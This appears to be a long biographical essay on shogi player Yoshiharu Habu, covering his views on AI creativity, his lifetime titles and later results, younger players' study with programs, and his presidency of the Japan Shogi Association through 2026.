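The drone example is now dated, because by 2026 an ordinary multimodal model can often recognise a new kind of object from a description or a few pictures in the user's request. Habu's more technical point is less dated. Most models still do not change their weights while answering, so they use the new examples without permanently learning from them.

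He also said that shogi programs choose each move afresh, so their play can look inconsistent to people, who expect a strategy. He thought people would continue to find this strange. This is a fair description of watching a program, but not much of a criticism of one. Programs look many turns ahead at each move, and keeping to an earlier plan would not improve their play when the current position favours another.

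### Creativity and the pear mascot

When asked what AI still could not do, Habu said that AI and people each had their own kind of creativity. He said random choice could stop a program from repeating itself but would not produce a breakthrough. In his account, a creative idea scores badly at first, perhaps −300 or −500 on an evaluation function, so the program drops it. In real games, a line often stays negative for ten or twenty moves before it turns positive.

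The argument has a gap, because a program can accept a bad-looking move if the benefit appears within its search. Training on finished games helps with more distant benefits, since the evaluation function learns which unpromising positions tend to end in wins. AlphaZero's chess games became known for sacrifices that brought an advantage only much later. AlphaGo had already provided a difficult case for the argument in its second game against Lee, when it played a move that it estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. Commentators first thought the move might be a mistake. Human judgment filtered out a creative move that the program kept, as Habu's story of the revived openings would suggest.

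Habu said that an AI that studied enough prize-winning research might produce work worthy of a Nobel Prize, and that AI could compose like Bach or paint like Rembrandt. But he said it could never create a *yuru-kyara*, one of the deliberately loose, slightly clumsy mascots that Japanese towns and companies use for publicity. His example was Funassyi, an excitable pear from the city of Funabashi. Nobody can quite tell whether such a character means anything, and Habu thought only people were capable of this kind of sloppiness.

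Habu was right to take the Nobel Prize seriously. Demis Hassabis, whom he had interviewed in London, shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Habu was wrong to say that AI could not make mascots like Funassyi at all. In 2026 anyone can ask an image model for a sulky radish in rain boots and have twenty in a few minutes. Meaningless characters can also become popular. In early 2025 children around the world took up a set of AI-generated creatures with nonsense Italian names, including a shark in trainers and a ballerina with a cappuccino cup for a head. People wrote the requests, chose the funniest results and passed them on, but that does not make Habu's claim correct, because Funassyi also needed a person inside the suit.

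NHK's *番組カタログ 2025年4月版* (2025) lists a documentary that shows AI "creating" a new story for *Black Jack*, a manga by the late Osamu Tezuka. This experiment is better known, but it tests whether AI can work in a dead master's style, which Habu had already conceded it could do with Bach and Rembrandt.

Anzai was more careful than Habu, a layman, who said "never". Anzai thought AI would struggle to design products that people really loved, because feelings shift with circumstances, but said he could not rule it out. He made that reservation four times during the discussion, on different subjects.

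### Control, ethics and jobs

Anzai also asked whether an AI might develop its own goals, so that a shogi program would want to play shogi. He thought this unlikely for now but not impossible. Programs already played moves their makers had not foreseen, and he concluded that work on ethics and law was urgent.

Habu responded by asking whether it would be right to make robots work 24 hours a day, all year, if AI did acquire emotions and ambitions. He admitted that this was nearly science fiction, but thought researchers should consider it if the chance of it happening was above zero. Anzai answered that a robot with a goal would keep working, but that emotion acts as a brake on people, so an expert in any field who feels uneasy will step back, however deeply absorbed. Fear is more useful in this account than in Habu's explanation of why programs find moves that people miss.

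Habu was relaxed about how society would come to accept AI. He recalled that when automatic ticket gates replaced railway staff who punched tickets by hand, passengers resisted a little before they stopped noticing the gates. He expected self-driving cars to be the test case, and thought that if they arrived smoothly, people would accept AI elsewhere. He considered AI best at optimisation and found it natural to rely on it for infrastructure, energy and food. In education, he hoped it would refine basic teaching for millions of people and tailor lessons to each learner, while humans would still do some of the work of developing people.

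The ticket-gate comparison does not fit well with his other remarks. A gate does one thing, and any passenger can see whether it has worked. Habu had just warned about systems whose reasoning nobody can see and which may fail in unfamiliar situations. People might well get used to those systems too, but that would not show that they were safe.

Habu said little about jobs or regulation. The moderator raised the fear of unemployment and Yamanishi discussed which work machines might take over, but Habu did not address either point. He proposed no law, regulator or limit on development.

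In February 2018, Kodansha published *Ningen no mirai AI no mirai* ("The Future of Humans, the Future of AI"), a book of conversations between Habu and Shinya Yamanaka. Yamanaka had shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for turning adult cells back into stem cells that can develop into many kinds of tissue. The National Diet Library's record lists chapters on the forefront of that research, why shogi players lost to AI, whether AI will rule humans and whether medicine will one day defeat every disease. The publisher billed the book as a prediction of the world in 10 and 100 years.

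*Yoshiharu Habu and the A.I. Generation* (Radel, 2018) is a translation of a television documentary about the young professionals who had grown up with strong shogi programs and were then challenging Habu. In the documentary, Habu says that AI is strong but that players should not treat it as absolutely correct.

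## Lifetime titles, the Association presidency and learning from AI, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Habu was losing titles while he explained AI to television viewers and business leaders. He defended the Kisei in July, his 98th major title. By mid-October he had lost the Ōi to Tatsuya Sugai and the Ōza to Taichi Nakamura, both in their twenties, and held only the Kisei. But he had won that year's Ryūō qualifying tournament, which gave him another match against Akira Watanabe.

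### Eisei Nanakan

The Ryūō was the only lifetime title Habu still lacked. He had won his sixth Ryūō in 2002 and needed a seventh. Watanabe had since beaten him in the 2008 match, which would have earned either player the lifetime title, and again in 2010. On 5 December 2017, in the southern town of Ibusuki, Habu won the fifth game in 87 moves and the match 4–1, according to The Japan Times (2017). At 47, he had completed what the Japanese press calls Eisei Nanakan (also read Eisei Shichikan), the "lifetime seven crowns", 22 years after he first qualified for a lifetime title.

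| Lifetime title | Year Habu qualified | Qualifying win |
|---|---|---|
| Kiō | 1995 | Fifth in a row |
| Kisei | 1995 | Fifth in all |
| Ōza | 1996 | Fifth in a row |
| Ōi | 1997 | Fifth in a row |
| Ōshō | 2007 | Tenth in all |
| Meijin | 2008 | Fifth in all |
| Ryūō | 2017 | Seventh in all |

Guinness World Records limits the record to the "traditional titles", presumably to leave out the newly added Eiō, which Habu has never won.

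The Ryūō win was also his 99th major title, and he has not won another since. Keidanren's magazine lists the 99 as 24 Ōza, 18 Ōi, 16 Kisei, 13 Kiō, 12 Ōshō, 9 Meijin and 7 Ryūō titles.

On 5 January 2018 the government announced that Habu and the Go player Yūta Iyama would receive the People's Honour Award, which prime ministers have mostly given to athletes and entertainers. In February they became the first board-game players to receive it. In October 2017 Iyama had held all seven major Go titles at once for the second time.

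The Japan Times had already praised the two men together in December. It argued that their feats meant more now that programs could beat everyone, because matches between people have a drama that computers cannot create just by winning. The audience's continued interest supports this, but programs now add to the drama too. Habu said in 2022 that the winning chances shown on screen let viewers see how precarious both players' positions were.

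### Five tries for a hundredth title

Habu had three chances to win his hundredth title in 2018 and has had two more since.

| Match | Opponent | Opponent's age | Habu's age | Habu's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meijin, 2018 | Amahiko Satō | 30 | 47 | Lost 2–4 |
| Kisei, 2018 | Masayuki Toyoshima | 28 | 47 | Lost 2–3 |
| Ryūō, 2018 | Akihito Hirose | 31 | 48 | Lost 3–4 |
| Ryūō, 2020 | Masayuki Toyoshima | 30 | 50 | Lost 1–4 |
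| Ōshō, 2023 | Sōta Fujii | 20 | 52 | Lost 2–4 |

The loss to Hirose on 21 December 2018 left Habu without a major title for the first time in 27 years. A player who loses the Ryūō title may go by "former Ryūō" for a year, but Habu asked the Association to call him 9-dan instead.

He was still winning many games. In March 2019 he won the NHK Cup for the eleventh time, and in June he broke Ōyama's record of 1,433 career wins. According to Number Web, he earned his 2020 title chance by beating Tadahisa Maruyama, another member of the Habu generation.

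In 2022 Habu dropped out of the A class, the top tier of the Meijin ladder, after 29 seasons there or as Meijin. That autumn he won all six of his games in the Ōshō challengers' league, which earned him his first title match against Fujii, who held five titles. They split the first four games, and Fujii won the next two.

### How the AI generation studied

The documentary that Radel translated follows the Meijin and Kisei matches of 2018 and shows how younger players prepared. Its narrator, the newly qualified professional Asuto Saitō, studies at home with the program Pompoko and meets older colleagues to try out new openings. One colleague, Eiji Iijima, says a new strategy no longer lasts even a year because programs find an answer so quickly.

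Toyoshima took this kind of study further than most. He played more than a thousand practice games against a program before his 2014 Denōsen match, and was the only professional to win that year. He then gave up study groups and worked alone with programs from morning to night, so colleagues in Osaka rarely saw him. Habu, by contrast, had learned in Shima's study group with his closest competitors.

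The Denōsen took place in the spring and the Ōza match in the autumn, so Toyoshima had already played those thousand games when he lost the 2014 Ōza match to Habu. Practice with a program evidently did not make him better than Habu straight away. The documentary, however, presents this solitary study as a response to that loss.

In the first game of the 2018 Kisei match, Toyoshima had used 11 minutes by move 42, while Habu had used 53. Toyoshima had prepared the opening, so he could save his time for the middle game, and he won.

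In the fourth game, Habu answered an attack with a pawn drop deep in Toyoshima's camp. Toyoshima had studied the position many times but thought the drop too risky for Habu to play. Toyoshima spent 32 minutes on his next move and 49 on a later one. By move 72 he had used 174 of his 240 minutes, 50 more than Habu. Short of time, he chose the wrong square for a knight and lost.

Before the deciding game, Toyoshima studied less with programs, watched television and read manga. During the game he dropped a rook behind his own king, where it attacked nothing. Habu had not considered the move and said it did not feel like an idea from software. Toyoshima won the game and his first major title. The move suggests creativity, but his years of study with programs had also helped him win.

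Habu usually let opponents play their best openings, and he told the filmmakers that a player has to face an opponent's strengths sooner or later. For most of his career that was a good way to learn, but it became riskier once opponents could prepare forty moves of analysis with a program.

Habu could still win from positions that programs scored against him. In the first game against Satō, he moved his king on move 47 when dropping a silver beside it looked safer. The score on the broadcast went from −660 to +580 for Habu, and he won. A program's score already assumes best play, so a player's own move should not raise it. A jump like this means either that the program underrated the move or that the opponent replied badly. The documentary presents the game as evidence that Habu's judgement was better than the program's, which may be right, but one game is weak evidence.

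Habu refused to treat programs as absolutely correct because each year's version makes the last one obsolete, so the current version must have flaws too. His reasoning is sound, but it doesn't help a player much during a game, since the most reliable way to find those flaws may be to wait for next year's program.

### Age or AI

Habu's career totals show roughly when his results declined.

| Period | Habu's age | Wins | Games | Winning percentage |
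|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1985 to November 2014 | 15–44 | 1,300 | 1,801 | 72% |
| November 2014 to June 2019 | 44–48 | 134 | 226 | 59% |
| June 2019 to November 2025 | 48–55 | 166 | about 305 | about 54% |

The drop between the first two rows came as Habu reached his mid-forties, but programs were also overtaking professionals at about that time, so the timing alone isn't enough to separate the effects of age and AI.

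Age is enough to explain why Habu lost his titles. Nakahara lost his last title at 45 and Tanigawa at 42, both long before programs could challenge a professional. Ōyama, who still held a title at 59, was the exception. Habu held a title until he was 48, later than most great players who never had to contend with AI.

Age explains Habu's results after 2018 less well, because he left the A class and then recovered, winning six straight games against some of the best players in the country. A player who wins half his games against such opponents has a 1 in 64 chance of winning six in a row. Luck may have played a part, but he had probably also adapted to the openings that programs had made popular.

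Programs may also have made experience less of an advantage for older players. A veteran used to know openings that a newcomer had never seen, but now the newcomer can look them up and have a program evaluate each one. In 2026 Hirose, at 39, was the oldest player in the A class, where Ōyama had played until he died at 69. But in 2020 Habu and Maruyama, both about 50, had played each other for a place in the Ryūō title match, so programs had not stopped their generation from competing at that level by then.

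Habu attributed his own difficulty to experience. In January 2022 he told Fujii that he now judged positions more carefully and broadly, but that this had made him less bold. Hirose, a generation younger, complains that he takes longer to recover after a game (Tamaru, in *「下馬評は良くなかった」伊藤匠から王座奪取の広瀬章人39歳*).

My best reading of this evidence would put age first and AI second, but nobody can rerun Habu's fifties without the programs.

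### Habu's advice on studying with AI

Habu came to use programs more despite the doubts he had voiced in 2017. By 2020 he thought he would be "a fool not to take advantage of a computer", he told Business Insider Japan. Until a few years earlier he had used programs only to check for forced mates, but now he also used them to assess positions from games that interested him.

He called those assessments probabilistic, not absolute, and said that following a dozen or more recommended moves had ended badly quite a few times. He expected players to need five to ten years to work out a good way to learn from AI, and thought the young would find it easier.

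In July 2021 Habu lectured on how a player discovers the next move, at a University of Tokyo public event with the neuroscientist Kuniyoshi Sakai and the AI researcher Kazuyuki Aihara. The programme listed 50 places in the hall and 3,000 online, and a discussion among the three speakers on how people should solve problems.

In the January 2022 conversation, Fujii said a program's score is not absolute because it shows how easily a program would win from the position, and a person may find winning harder. Habu added that a 90% chance of winning can fall to 5% or even zero after the second-best move. If a winning line requires ten exact moves in a row and a player finds each one 95% of the time, the player will find all ten only about 60% of the time, even if the program gives the position a very high score.

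Habu also said that people elsewhere used AI to make life easier, while shogi players used it to improve their own skill. He described Fujii as belonging to the first generation for whom AI was nothing special. But Fujii had already learned to calculate before programs helped him. He began using them only around the middle of 2016, according to FPCJ's *Junior High School Prodigy Saves Shogi* (2017), and turned professional that October. He had been entering a national contest for solving mating problems since his first year of primary school, and had already won it twice. He told Habu that a hard problem could take hours, which trained him to think for a long time about difficult positions.

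This fits the advice Habu gave in Shingaku Soken in April 2026. He wrote that before AI, players built on what they already knew, like climbers going up a mountain one step at a time. He compared a player who leaves the thinking to AI and then meets an unexpected move to someone dropped by helicopter at 1,000 metres and told to climb from there. Without a working compass, the player doesn't know which way to go. Habu advised players to learn why a move is good and how the position came about, not just which move the program recommends.

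Toyoshima's fourth game in 2018 was a mild example of this. He had studied the pawn drop, so he was not completely at a loss, but he had not expected to face it and had to work out a reply with his clock running.

Habu wrote that people who bring their own questions to AI can keep improving without a teacher, and guessed that they might learn in six months what used to take five years. He did not conclude that AI weakens thinking, but he thought using it only to avoid tedious work was a waste. He suggested sometimes doing without it, by facing an unfamiliar position alone, arguing a question out with other people, or going somewhere new.

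He also wrote that he was still working out how to use AI, six years into a process he had predicted would take five to ten. He said age and experience made no difference to this search because everyone was starting from the same point, but his 2020 view that the young had an advantage looks closer to the truth.

### President of the Association

On 4 April 2023, a few weeks after Habu's match with Fujii, Yasumitsu Satō announced that he would step down as president of the Japan Shogi Association. Habu said the same day that he would run for the board. He said he wanted to do all he could for the Association as it prepared for its centenary in 2024. The members elected him to the board on 9 June, and the other directors chose him as president.

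Satō had set out the main projects in early 2022, when he appealed for donations in Keidanren's magazine. The Association's halls in Tokyo and Osaka dated from 1976 and 1981 and needed better access, security and equipment for streaming games. The Association would build a new Tokyo hall in the same district, Sendagaya, and move the western hall from Osaka to nearby Takatsuki. Both new halls opened while Habu was president. He was also president in October 2023, when Fujii became the first player to hold all eight major titles at once.

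Habu did not make AI a theme of his presidency. The Association's best-known AI project, a system for recording games automatically, was already five years old. It began in 2018, when Moriuchi, then a director, asked an engineer at the electronics company Ricoh whether his backgammon recorder could be adapted to shogi. The Association had more than 3,000 official games a year to record and too few apprentices to do it. Ricoh's system watches the board through a ceiling camera, and its engineers trained it on about 20,000 pictures of pieces. (This camera system accounts for most of the deep learning in Business Insider Japan's article.)

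On 1 April 2025 Habu announced that he would not stand again. He said he had done what he set out to do with the centenary and the buildings, and wanted to concentrate on playing. Ichiyo Shimizu, who had lost to Akara in 2010, succeeded him that June and became the Association's first woman president.

The general meeting of June 2025 also approved a rule that a woman who wins the Hakurei, the top women's title, five times may become a full professional without taking the special entrance examination. Women could already try to qualify through that examination or the apprentice school, but none had succeeded. Tomoka Nishiyama, one of the two strongest women's professionals, had failed the examination in January 2025 by three games to two.

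Nishiyama won her fifth Hakurei on 10 October 2026 by beating Kana Fukuma 4–1. She had two weeks to apply and did so on 23 October, the day before the deadline. Three days later she told reporters that she wanted to play stronger opponents. According to Tamaru, in *初の女性棋士・西山朋佳31歳決断の経緯と“3大問題点*, she will become a 4-dan on 1 April 2027, the first woman to do so. She will start outside the Meijin classes and must earn a place in them through results elsewhere, while keeping up a full schedule of women's tournaments.

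Habu was president in the months before the vote, so he shares some responsibility for the change. It is less clear whether the idea was his, and the members made the final decision.

### Back to playing

On 26 November 2025 Habu beat Shōta Chida in the Asahi Cup qualifier and became the first professional to win 1,600 official games, against 731 losses. Chida was one of the professionals most enthusiastic about using shogi programs. Habu earned about 15 million yen from tournaments that year, ninth among all players but less than a tenth of his 1995 total.

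Two weeks earlier, Fujii had qualified for the lifetime Ryūō title at 23, Jiji Press reported. He had won the Ryūō five times in a row, starting in 2021, whereas Habu qualified 28 years after first winning it.

In December 2026 Habu is 56 and still an active 9-dan player. He plays in class B2, the third of the five Meijin classes, and in the second class of the Ryūō. The Japan Shogi Association's *第85期名人戦・順位戦 Ｂ級１組* (2026) shows Yasumitsu Satō, a year older than Habu, still playing one Meijin class above him.

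Habu also played in the 2026 Ōza qualifying tournament, where he lost to Hirose. Hirose went on to beat Fujii and then took the title from Takumi Itō, 3–2, on 27 October. It was Hirose's first major title since he took Habu's last one eight years earlier.
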